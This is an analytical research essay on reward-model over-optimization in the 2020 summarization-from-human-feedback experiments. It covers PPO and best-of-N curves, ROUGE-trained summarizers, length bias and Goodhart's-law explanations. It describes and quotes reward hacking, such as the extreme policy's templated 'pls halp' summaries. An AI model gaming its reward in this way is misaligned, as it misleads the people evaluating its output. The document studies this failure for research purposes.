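Optimizing against a reward model gave the best summaries in the paper, but when the team pushed further, it gave worse ones than light optimization had. The result depended on how far they optimized and against which reward model. The curve is the only evidence the team published on where PPO goes from producing better summaries to producing worse ones, and it has several weaknesses as a guide to that point.

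### How many labels lie behind each point

The paper does not give the number of comparisons behind each point on the curve. It does list the labels used to train the final reward model, including comparisons of the three listed rm3 policies with the reference summaries. There are 981 for the policy with a coefficient of 0.10, 215 for 0.07 and 208 for 0.05. The plot may use these labels, or the team may have collected others for it. The list has no entry for the 250-nat policy, so at least some of the curve's labels must have come from elsewhere.

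If the counts are typical, they are enough to show a large fall but not to find the peak. With a preference score near 50%, 981 labels give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and about 210 labels give 3.4. Error bars throughout the paper show one standard error, so even with perfect sampling the true value would lie outside the bar about one time in three. The difference between two policies with 210 labels each has a standard error of 4.9 points. A 20-point fall would be four standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. A 5-point difference would be one standard error, and neighboring policies near the top of a smooth curve might well differ by less than 5 points. Making a 5-point difference equal two standard errors would have taken about 800 labels per policy.

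These calculations treat every label as independent, but OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to do the labeling, usually with only one label per comparison, and each contractor's tastes affect all of their choices. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the error bars show.

The released dataset contains at least some comparisons of this kind. Stiennon and colleagues give an example record that compares the reference summary with one from a PPO policy trained against rm3 and labeled "kl10", probably the one at 9.4 nats. The labeler chose the reference with a confidence of 8 on a nine-point scale. Each record also includes an anonymous code for the labeler, so a reader could recount the scores for every policy in the data and check how much they depend on a few people. The documentation does not list the policies covered, so a reader would have to search the files to find out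 whether they include labels for the 250-nat policy.

### One reward model, and not the final one

The curve comes from optimizing against a single reward model, rm3. For each reward model, the team trained between three and ten versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons, because the order of the data and the starting weights of the last layer both affected the result. Two versions trained on the same labels could therefore make different mistakes for PPO to exploit. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not measure how well a reward model withstands optimization, so the version they kept was not necessarily the one whose curve would peak latest. The researchers report no PPO sweep against a second reward model and no repeated PPO runs, although the 2019 team had found that separate runs varied considerably.

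There is no such curve for the final models. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy stopped at 18.0 nats and the larger one at 14.0, and nobody knows whether either had passed its peak. Winning 61% of comparisons with the references doesn't rule that out, because a policy can be past its peak and still beat the references comfortably. A KL coefficient of 0.10 or 0.03 might have produced a better policy.

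There is reason to think the final reward model's peak came later than rm3's. Between the two generations, the team added about 17,600 comparisons, and about 12,000 of these included a summary from one of the three listed rm3 policies. In more than 8,000, both summaries came from the same policy, one of the two that had moved farthest from the baseline. The final reward model was therefore trained on human judgments of the kind of text that rm3 had overrated, so it would be harder for a policy to raise its score in the same ways. It could still do so in new ways. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, optimized against a reward model of the same size, moved almost as far from the baseline as the farthest of the three.

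A sweep would have settled the question, but it would have required a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues report that training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, so six policies of that size would have taken about 1,900, before any labeling. The team plotted best-of-N results for the final reward models, but best-of-N cannot get close to 18 nats.

The curve also covers only one size of policy and reward model. In the paper's tests, each doubling of the reward model's size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy in predicting labelers' choices, compared with 1.1 for each doubling of the training data. Larger policies might also be better at finding a reward model's mistakes. Because the team changed both sizes together, comparing the two final policies cannot separate these effects, and the curve doesn't measure either one.

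### What labelers did not rate

Each comparison behind the curve records only whether a labeler preferred the policy's summary to the reference. The team collected separate scores for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality only for the policies it kept and their baselines. So the curve shows that labelers came to like the summaries less, but not which quality declined first. The same curve could result from summaries becoming less accurate while staying fluent, or harder to read while staying accurate. These problems would need different remedies, because a reader can see bad grammar at once but has to check the post to catch a false statement.

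The curve isn't corrected for length, either. The final policies' ratings improved as their summaries got longer. The same may be true of the rm3 policies, in which case some of the early rise on the curve reflects longer summaries. The reward models favored length even more than the labelers did. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76% of the time.

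The limit of 48 tokens restrained this bias. Once a summary reaches the limit, a policy can gain more reward only through the wording. Without a limit, over-optimization might have produced ever longer summaries, and the ratings might have peaked at a different point. The limit also means that the distances in nats do not carry over to other tasks. Nineteen nats over a 48-token summary is 0.4 nats per token, but over a 500-token answer it would be 0.04, about the same as the early rm1 policy in the table.

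The KL divergence also doesn't match what the labelers read. It describes the full range of summaries a policy could write, but in its final evaluations the team sampled every model at temperature 0, where the model always picks the token it considers most likely, because this gave better summaries than random sampling. If the sweep was sampled the same way, the labelers saw one fixed summary per post from each policy, and two policies with the same KL divergence from the baseline could look quite different or almost identical to them.

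The posts were also narrow in subject, since most came from relationship forums. A summary of such a post usually gives the writer's age, the problem and the question to the readers, and a policy can overdo any of these. The final policies' good results on news suggest that they learned something general about summarizing from moderate optimization. The team did not test the over-optimized policies on news articles, which rm3 was not trained on, so it is unknown whether their ratings would have begun to fall earlier there.

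## Does the same fall appear with best-of-N or with ROUGE?

The 2020 curve comes from one training algorithm, PPO, and one kind of score, a reward model trained on labelers' choices. Either could have caused the fall, since PPO might damage a policy's writing in ways that have little to do with the score, and a learned score might have weaknesses that a fixed formula like ROUGE lacks. In a second experiment, Stiennon and colleagues replaced PPO with best-of-N sampling and selected summaries by ROUGE as well as by reward models.

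### A test without training

For best-of-N, the team sampled summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, with N as high as 2048. They used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likelier tokens but still gives a different summary on most draws. They selected summaries separately with ROUGE, the two final reward models, and an earlier version of the smaller one trained on about three quarters of the data. That earlier version is almost certainly rm3, which had 73% as many comparisons as the final models. If so, labelers judged summaries from two ways of optimizing the same reward model.

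Best-of-N avoids most of the problems that can arise in PPO training. It leaves the baseline's weights unchanged and only selects among its summaries, so a badly chosen learning rate or an unlucky training run cannot affect the result. If the selected summaries get worse as N grows, the measure must be ranking worse summaries above better ones.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of scores, so it can fairly compare measures that use different units. In PPO, doubling every ROUGE score would change the balance between the score and the KL penalty, so a fair comparison of ROUGE with a reward model would require a suitable KL coefficient for each. With best-of-N, the same N moves the distribution of selected summaries equally far from the baseline under either measure, as long as ties are rare. Beirami and colleagues proved that the best of N draws can beat a single fresh draw at most N/(N+1) of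 the time, which is 98% for N = 64. Selecting by ROUGE or by a reward model comes close to that limit on the score used for selection, so any difference in the labelers' ratings reflects how well each score matches what labelers like.

Best-of-N can only return summaries that the baseline writes. If the baseline would write a given summary once in 100,000 attempts, that summary has about a 2% chance of appearing among 2048 draws. Best-of-N therefore tests how well a measure ranks fairly ordinary summaries, but gives little evidence of how it scores the strange text that a heavily trained policy can produce.

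### ROUGE fell first

Labelers' preference for the ROUGE-selected summaries peaked sooner and substantially lower than for summaries selected by any of the reward models, then declined much faster. The team put the start of ROUGE's over-optimization at only a few bits of selection. Each bit halves the pool of acceptable summaries, so three or four bits correspond to an N between about 8 and 40, depending on whether one measures bits by log N or by KL divergence.

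It is harder to tell whether the reward-model lines fall at all by N = 2048, because Stiennon and colleagues published these results only as a plot and described the reward models only by comparison with ROUGE. Any fall came later and was gentler than ROUGE's, but their description would also fit a plateau.

There may have been too few labels to tell these apart. The team's list of training labels includes comparisons of reference summaries with summaries that rm3 selected: 393 for N = 8, 52 for N = 64, 602 for N = 128, 307 for N = 256 and 52 for N = 512. The standard error is about 2 percentage points for the largest group and 7 for the smallest. If the plot is based on similar numbers of labels, it could show a large gap between ROUGE and the reward models but could easily miss a dip of 3 or 4 points at the end of one line. The list has nothing above N = 512, so the team must have collected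 the labels for the largest N separately.

ROUGE's early fall is possible because a summary can share more words with the reference without being closer to it in meaning. For example, "My mother won't talk to my boyfriend" and "My boyfriend won't talk to my mother" contain exactly the same words and share five of their six word pairs. The fall is still surprising because the reference itself has the highest possible ROUGE score and would tie with itself at a preference score of 50%. One might therefore expect a larger N to bring the selected summary closer to the reference and its preference score closer to 50%.

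ROUGE scores matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between two summaries from the supervised baselines. Low accuracy alone would make ratings rise slowly with N and then level off. But labelers liked the best of 2048 less than the best of 20, so the very highest ROUGE scores must go unusually often to summaries with faults that leave the score unchanged or raise it. On pairs of summaries from the policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement with labelers dropped to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models still did better than chance.

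*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. ROUGE followed the second pattern. The reward models followed either the first or the second, because a plot that stops at N = 2048 cannot rule out a later fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which best-of-N performance typically rose and then fell as N increased, so performance can fall under selection alone, without training.

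### Comparing best-of-N with PPO

Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers gave equal ratings to PPO and best-of-N policies with the same average reward. This is some evidence that PPO itself doesn't cause the fall, since its summaries should have looked worse at equal reward if it were damaging the writing in ways the reward model missed. At least in the range both methods can reach, the reward model's score seems to determine how much labelers like a summary, whichever method produced it.

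The paper mentions this finding without plotting it, but the list of training labels offers a hint of how the team made the comparison. Labelers compared summaries from three best-of-N policies with summaries from the three rm3 PPO policies in these pairs:

| Best-of-N policy | Its KL (nats) | PPO policy's KL coefficient | Its KL (nats) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 8 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 752 |
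| N = 64 | 3.2 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 218 |
| N = 512 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 19.0 | 216 |

The researchers do not explain the pairing, but the most likely reason is that the two policies in each row earned similar rewards. If so, PPO had to move about three to four times as far from the baseline to get a similar reward to best-of-N. The finding of "about equally good" is also imprecise. With about 217 comparisons, the standard error is 3.4 points, so a real difference of 5 points could have gone unnoticed.

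Later work cited by Beirami and colleagues shows that, as N grows, best-of-N comes close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 2048 draws scores on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Any method needs a KL divergence of at least 5.9 nats to reach that average, and best-of-N uses 6.6.

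Part of the gap between PPO and best-of-N may come from how the distances are defined. The best-of-N formula gives the distance from the baseline sampled at temperature 0.7. If the PPO figures give the distance from the baseline at its normal temperature, the best-of-N figures leave out the difference between these two versions of the baseline. A difference of 0.1 nats per token would add 4 nats over a 40-token summary. That could explain the 2.6-nat gap in the table's first row but not the gap of almost 14 nats in the last.

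The best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the baseline, close to the 3.8 nats of the most lightly optimized of the three PPO policies, yet the team seems to have treated the 9.4-nat PPO policy as equivalent to best-of-64. Average reward is therefore a better common scale than KL divergence, though only for policies optimized against the same reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later compared best-of-N and PPO using a large reward model in place of the labelers.

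If the ratio of three or four holds, the 6.6 nats of best-of-2048 correspond to a PPO policy at around 20 to 25 nats, slightly beyond the last row of the table, while the PPO curve runs to 250. The best-of-N experiment therefore probably ended long before it applied the pressure that produced PPO's worst summaries, so the lack of a steep fall in the reward-model lines does not show that best-of-N is safer than PPO.

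### Earlier attempts to optimize ROUGE

Researchers had trained summarizers directly on ROUGE for years before the 2020 paper, and a few had asked people to rate the results. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a recurrent neural network, an older design than the models in the OpenAI papers, to imitate reference summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. They then trained one version further by reinforcement learning alone, with ROUGE-L as the reward, and another by combining that reward with continued imitation. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

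They then took 100 test articles and had five crowd workers rate each model's summary of each article from 1 to 10, once for readability and once for relevance. The workers did not know which model had written which summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
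| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-L by a wide margin and the worst summaries. Readability fell 2.6 points below that of the starting model, and relevance fell 0.8 points. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. The ROUGE-only summary of a story about a racing driver scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 for the imitation model's summary, but ended with fragments such as "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." ROUGE doesn't measure grammar, so a fragment that happens to match words in the reference can still raise the score. With ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

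The combined version scored higher than the imitation model on both human ratings and all three ROUGE measures. Its advantage in the ratings was only about 0.3 points, and Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error, so this gain is much less certain than the collapse in readability. The imitation objective in the combined version played much the same role as the KL penalty in the 2020 experiments. Three models are too few to trace a curve, but the results fit the 2020 pattern, in which some optimization helps and more of it hurts.

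ROUGE can also be a useful reward if the system limits what the reward can change. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) introduced a system in which one network learns by reinforcement, with ROUGE as its reward, to select sentences from an article, and a second network rewrites them. The second network learns only by imitation, so optimizing for ROUGE cannot spoil its grammar. Crowd workers, three for each of 100 articles, ranked the system's summaries above those of the model from *Get To The Point* for both relevance and readability.

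*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used that system to compare ROUGE directly with a learned reward. The researchers started from existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. ROUGE was poor at ranking summaries of the same article. Its correlation with the human ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version, and people rated only about 40% of the summaries it identified as good to be good. The researchers then fitted a reward to the ratings with a version of the logistic loss that OpenAI's papers use. On ratings held out from training, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were good.

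They replaced ROUGE with this reward in the sentence-selecting network and asked three people to rate summaries of 20 articles on a three-point scale. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The learned-reward version was rated higher on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version on 15%. All three ROUGE scores fell slightly (ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2). Two of the new summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with six of the old ones.

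The same reversal appeared in a second test, on summaries made only of copied sentences. Five people rated three systems' summaries of 30 articles. The system with the learned reward had the highest human rating, 2.52, followed by the others at 2.27 and 1.66. Ranking the systems by ROUGE gave exactly the opposite order.

These samples are small, and the learned reward was not the only difference between the systems. In the first test, Böhm and colleagues also made the new version stop adding sentences once it reached 1.2 times the reference's length, which may have reduced the redundancy. In the second, the winning system used a different learning algorithm and received a bonus for selecting the opening sentences, which works well for news. More importantly, they trained each system at only one optimization strength. Their results favor the learned reward at that strength, but they did not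 test whether stronger optimization would make it fail.

The 2020 best-of-N experiment makes that missing comparison over a range of strengths, and the learned reward again does better. Selection by ROUGE went wrong within the first few dozen draws, among summaries the baseline could easily write, while selection by the reward models kept working through far more draws and reached a much higher peak. The reward model rm3 also failed under strong enough PPO optimization, but a fixed formula had failed in the same way years earlier. Optimization can find summaries that score well and read badly even when the measure is neither a neural network nor based on human judgments.

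## What did the over-optimized summaries look like?

Summarizers trained on ROUGE alone ended their summaries in broken fragments. Heavy optimization against the reward model rm3 produced summaries that were bad in a stranger way. Stiennon and colleagues printed eight of them beside the reference summaries for the same posts, all from the most extreme policy on the 2020 curve, 250 nats from the supervised baseline.

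In one reference summary, a landlord has not repaired a broken fridge despite numerous discussions. The policy's version opens with "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". It then mentions a compromise offer and harm to the lease "both financially and relationally", insults the landlord, and makes a misspelled plea for help. The policy's other seven summaries follow the same pattern, whatever the post was about.

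### One template for every post

| Part of the summary | Typical wording | How many of the eight have it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone behaves obstinately | "stubbornly" | 8 (two use "insistently" or "obsessively") |
| A reason the behavior is unfair, with three question marks | "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" | 8 (six mention a compromise) |
| The harm it does | "negatively effecting" | 8 |
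| A meaningless tag | "thoghtwise" | 8 |
| An insult | "dumbass" | 8 |
| A closing plea | "pls halp" | 8 (five spell it "halp") |

The misspellings recur along with the phrases. "Postponees" appears in four summaries, and every "effecting" should be "affecting". Of the 32 words in the fridge summary, 23 appear in the same order in the summary about a roommate who pockets the rent. The KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy from collapsing onto one type of summary, and at 250 nats it had clearly failed.

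The policy applied the template even to posts that did not fit it. In one reference summary, a 28-year-old man in San Jose would only like to learn gymnastics. In the policy's version, he stubbornly puts off the hobby for "logistics reasons" and asks for a change to a nonexistent "policy". In another reference summary, the poster's girlfriend hides what she does on social networks, but in the policy's version she is snooping.

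The researchers called these summaries low quality but said they "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". That is fair for the summaries about the fridge, the rent and a girlfriend who keeps talking to her ex, but generous for those about gymnastics and the secretive girlfriend, at least judging by the reference summaries, since the paper does not print the posts. Still, nearly every summary keeps its post's topic. In 2019, by contrast, a policy trained with no penalty wrote the same gibberish after three unrelated excerpts. The difference is probably because the 2019 reward measured only how positive the text was, while rm3 was trained on people's judgments of each summary against its post, so a policy that ignored the post would have lost reward.

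It is unclear how early the template appeared, because the paper prints no samples from the three milder rm3 policies, at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Labelers compared thousands of summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats to help train the final reward models, so a reader could search the released comparisons for "thoghtwise". A distance of about 19 nats does not by itself produce such text. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, optimized against a better reward model, moved 18.0 nats from its baseline, and its printed summaries are fluent. The labeler gave full marks to one about a boyfriend who plays too many video games, which ends "What can I do to fix this?"

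### Traces of the template in the reward models

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the final reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was better by design. The table shows how often each model scored the better summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3-billion-parameter model | 6.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
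| Post's title | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Post's title | Same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Lead-3 | Same sentences in shuffled order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Reference summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Reference summary (embarrassing-stories forum) | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

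Both models were very good at telling whether a summary belonged to its post, which fits the fact that the over-optimized summaries kept the gist. The last row tests a change similar to the closing plea, using posts from r/tifu, a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Adding a pointless question to the summaries of these posts raised the smaller model's score about two times in three.

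The habit would work well for a reward model on most of the dataset. The instructions for rating coverage told labelers that a good summary should match the post's purpose, such as asking for advice. Ordinary summaries often end by asking for advice too. In the paper's rated summaries of three Reddit posts, all six from the two final policies end with a question, as do all three from the larger supervised baseline and two of the three references. The extreme policy's "pls halp" looks like an exaggeration of that ending.

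This link is an inference. The tests used the final reward models, but the eight summaries come from a policy optimized against rm3, an earlier model of the smaller size. Nobody published the same tests for rm3, which may have rewarded such questions more or less strongly. The larger model did not share this weakness, but it scored a title repeated twice above the single title 42% of the time. A policy optimized too far against that model might have written summaries with different flaws.

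The tests also leave most of the template unexplained, because none of them involved insults, misspellings or strings of question marks. The data preparation may help explain the insults. Before training the supervised baselines, the team removed reference summaries with a certain amount of profanity, so labelers probably saw few summaries that swore, and the reward model had little chance to learn how much labelers would dislike them.

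The conflict in the template has a faint parallel in one of the paper's examples of small corrections. A summary described someone whose friend had smashed their phone, and ended by saying that the writer had lost a good friend. When a labeler changed "friend" to "phone", the reward model's score fell by 0.64. One example cannot establish a general preference for drama, but here the reward model scored a correct ending well below a more dramatic wrong one.

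### Longer summaries

Summaries also grew longer in the policies that labelers liked. Correcting for length lowered the larger final policy's preference score from 70% to 65%.

The regression behind that correction can be written as

P(A preferred to B) = σ( q_A − q_B + c · log(L_A / L_B) )

where q_A and q_B are fitted quality scores for the two policies that wrote the summaries, L_A and L_B are the summaries' lengths, and c is the fitted effect of length. Equal lengths make the last term zero. A preference score of 70% corresponds to log odds of 0.85, and 65% to 0.62. The regression therefore attributes about 0.23 of the policy's lead over the references, or roughly a quarter, to its longer summaries.

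Using a single value of c assumes that extra length helps every policy equally. On news articles, though, extra characters went with a much larger gain in quality for the larger policy than for the references. If the same is true of Reddit summaries, the corrected score of 65% is off by an unknown amount. The team also compared quality at each summary length separately, which avoids this assumption, and the larger policy beat both the supervised baseline and the references across the whole range.

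Some of the added length matched labelers' preferences. When labelers compared two summaries from the same policy, they chose the longer one 54% of the time for the smaller supervised baseline, 57% for the larger one and 56% for the larger final policy. On that final policy's summaries, the smaller reward model scored the longer summary higher 62% of the time, and the larger reward model did so 60% of the time. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the reward models' extra preference for length is small and uncertain.

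The test with edited summaries gives clearer evidence of a bias. The larger reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter, but not those that made it longer. It scored the longer versions higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred them 88.6% of the time. For the shorter versions, the paper's main text gives 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people, a gap of about 14 points. An appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%, a gap of about 10 points, and the researchers do not explain why the two sets of figures differ.

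In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained summarizers on the same Reddit posts with the 2020 comparisons, but let them write up to 128 tokens instead of 48. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, a fifth of the value in OpenAI's main runs, the summaries doubled in length. In the comparisons used to train the reward models, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

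The researchers had hoped to prevent such effects by averaging the scores of five reward models, each pretrained from a different random starting point so that an error in one might not appear in the others. Averaging improved the summaries by several automatic measures, but the summaries still grew longer because all five models gave higher scores to longer summaries.

Eisenstein and colleagues used models as judges, so it is not known whether people would have disliked the longer summaries. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. When the penalty coefficient was lowered from 0.03 to 0.01, the lightest penalty, that judge's average score rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for policies trained against the five-model average, but fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for policies trained against a single reward model of the same size. The doubling in length therefore occurred around the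 point where this judge's scores were leveling off, but the judge may itself have been biased toward longer summaries.

Work on tasks other than summarization helps separate length from quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO at a KL coefficient of 0.04, close to OpenAI's 0.05. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the reward before and after training within each range. They also trained policies without a reward model, using a reward that rose as an answer approached a target length. Language models judged the results against the starting models.

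| Task | Length before PPO (tokens) | Length after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with reward model | Wins with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to general questions | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On the first task, nearly all the extra reward came from writing more. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three tasks, which suggests that, apart from writing more, the policies learned little from the reward models that these judges could detect.

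Length does not fully explain the wins, though. On the first task, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%, so training on length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty was responsible, since it discourages the easiest ways to add words, such as repetition. Without the penalty, the length-only policy won 53%.

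In the data for the first task, people chose the longer of two answers only 55.7% of the time, about the same rate as OpenAI's labelers. But among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model favored longer answers much more strongly than people did, and PPO then optimized for length.

Length remains a problem in current training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model doubled its average answer length on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the reward to account for length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that correcting a reward model's length bias before training often failed to keep the bias from returning during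 training. The developers now monitor length throughout training and recalibrate the reward model when a policy starts to exploit it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and answer length, including in reward models trained to have no length bias. A further correction left these correlations about the same or raised them.

The title of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states a broader worry that reducing a single bias redirects optimization pressure. Something like this may have happened in 2020, since the token limit left rm3's policies little to change except the wording, and the extreme policy's problems are clearest in its wording. Nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment with a looser limit.

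### Copying and vagueness

The 2019 policies had drifted toward copying whole sentences. The table gives the share of word pairs in the 2020 models' summaries that also occur in the source.

| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters: pretrained only | 66.7% | 76.3% |
| Supervised baseline | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Final policy | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters: pretrained only | 61.4% | 76.2% |
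| Supervised baseline | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Final policy | 46.0% | 51.2% |

Optimization slightly increased copying in the smaller model and slightly reduced it in the larger one, on both kinds of text. Both final policies copied less than the pretrained models from which their supervised baselines came. The paper does not report how much the extreme policy copied. It probably copied little, since phrases like "negatively effecting stability of cohabitation" are unlikely to come from Reddit posts, which suggests that heavy optimization reduced copying.

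Eisenstein and colleagues found some drift back toward copying on the same Reddit posts. At the coefficient of 0.01, the text that a summary shared with its post doubled in length. The meaning of this result depends on the measure, which they describe in one place as the longest common subsequence and in another as the longest common substring. A subsequence can skip characters, so it would tend to grow with the summary even if the policy copied no more than before. A substring is unbroken, so doubling it would mean that the policies lifted longer passages. The researchers interpreted the result as more copying, but the summaries had also doubled in length, so the shared text made up about the same proportion of each one as before.

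The summaries drifted differently when the researchers changed the reward. In a second experiment, they trained a news summarizer against a model that checked only whether the source supported the summary. At a coefficient of 0.03, the summaries rapidly became shorter and began to leave out numbers, probably because a short summary without figures makes fewer claims that could be wrong. In 2019, labelers who cared about accuracy had instead encouraged policies to copy.

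## Why did the reward model stop tracking the labelers?

PPO drove the extreme policy to write summaries quite unlike those rm3 had learned to score. Stiennon and colleagues list the source of both summaries in every training comparison, so a reader can work out how far the policies went beyond rm3's training data.

### The comparisons behind rm3

The table sorts each reward model's comparisons by the more heavily optimized summary in the pair. Distances are measured from the supervised baseline each policy started from. The two final reward models share one dataset, and their column totals slightly less than the 64,832 comparisons OpenAI released.

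| More heavily optimized summary in the pair | rm3 | Final reward models |
|---|---|---|
| None (only references and supervised models) | 38,160 | 40,650 |
| Up to 3.2 nats | 8,985 | 9,485 |
| 3.8 to 5.2 nats | 0 | 4,993 |
| 9.4 nats | 0 | 4,904 |
| 19.0 nats | 0 | 4,677 |
| Total | 47,145 | 64,709 |

In four out of five of rm3's comparisons, people or models trained only to imitate people wrote both summaries. The most heavily optimized summaries in the rest came from a best-of-63 policy that was 3.2 nats from its baseline and appeared in only 1,323 comparisons. Only one PPO policy contributed summaries, and it was 1.8 nats from its baseline. The rm3 policies that the paper lists start at 3.8 nats, and the curve extends to 250.

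Half of rm3's training comparisons included a reference summary, so it had learned from some text that the baseline would seldom write. But those summaries were ordinary Reddit writing, and PPO moves a policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, which may not resemble anything a Reddit user would write.

Unfamiliar text alone doesn't make a reward model fail. Neither final reward model had trained on news summaries, yet they agreed with labelers' choices between such summaries 62.4% and 66.5% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. No one had selected those summaries for their high scores, whereas optimization pushes a policy toward unfamiliar text that the reward model overrates.

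### Closer calls on optimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also measured agreement on pairs of summaries written by the same policy. The table gives agreement with a single labeler, with standard errors in parentheses, for two 6.7-billion-parameter policies.

| Judge | Supervised baseline's summaries | Final policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% (2.6) | 60.4% (5.9) |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% (1.1) | 62.3% (2.1) |
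| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 67.5% (1.1) | 57.4% (2.0) |

The larger reward model fell 7.4 points, about three standard errors, so its fall is probably real. The labelers' fall is larger but much less certain, because few pairs had more than one label.

Some of the decline probably comes from harder comparisons, because optimization tends to make a policy's summaries more alike. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on pairs from one optimized policy, compared with about 80% on the easiest pairs.

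A rough calculation separates the difficulty of the pairs from the quality of the reward model. If each labeler picks the more popular summary with probability p, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1−p)². Agreement of 70.8% gives p = 0.82, and agreement of 60.4% gives p = 0.73. Even a perfect reward model could match a single labeler with probability p at most. The larger reward model's accuracy was 61% of the way from chance (50%) to this limit on the baseline's summaries and 54% of the way on the final policy's, a difference well within the error. The smaller reward model fell from 54% to 32%.

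That second fall is harder to explain by difficulty. It is also surprising because PPO had optimized this policy against the larger reward model, so the policy could not have been exploiting mistakes particular to the smaller one. Either the two models share some mistakes, or the smaller one is less accurate on this kind of text even when no policy is optimized against it.

These figures come from a policy at 14 nats that labelers liked, far short of the extreme policy's 250.

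### Selection on noise

Gao and colleagues use four categories of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant set out in 2018, to separate the ways a reward model can mislead. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than random error. Suppose a summary's score is its true quality X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with the quality. Among all the summaries with a score of s, the average quality is

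E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E is an average and Var a variance. The formula is exact if quality and error both follow normal distributions, and close if quality is normal and the error is small and bounded. It holds because X and X + Z are then jointly normal, and the average of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance, Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z.

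If quality and error have equal variance, the last fraction is one half, so half of the predicted gain is real. For example, if both average zero, a summary that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The reward model predicts that it will beat a typical reference 98% of the time, but a summary of quality 2 would win 88% of the time. If the error has only a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the gain is real.

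The fraction of the predicted improvement that actually occurs is never negative, however noisy the reward model is. If the error has 99 times as much variance as the quality, the fraction is still 1%. This kind of noise therefore makes quality fall further short of the prediction as the score rises, but it never makes quality decline. That matches the early part of the 2020 curve, where labelers' preference rose more slowly than predicted, but not the later part, where it fell.

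If the reward model instead makes occasional enormous errors, very strong selection finds mostly those errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that average quality then falls back to that of the original model. It cannot fall further as long as the errors are independent of quality, because a better summary is still more likely than a worse one to clear any cutoff score. The "pls halp" summaries are plainly worse than what the supervised baseline normally writes, so independent errors cannot account for them.

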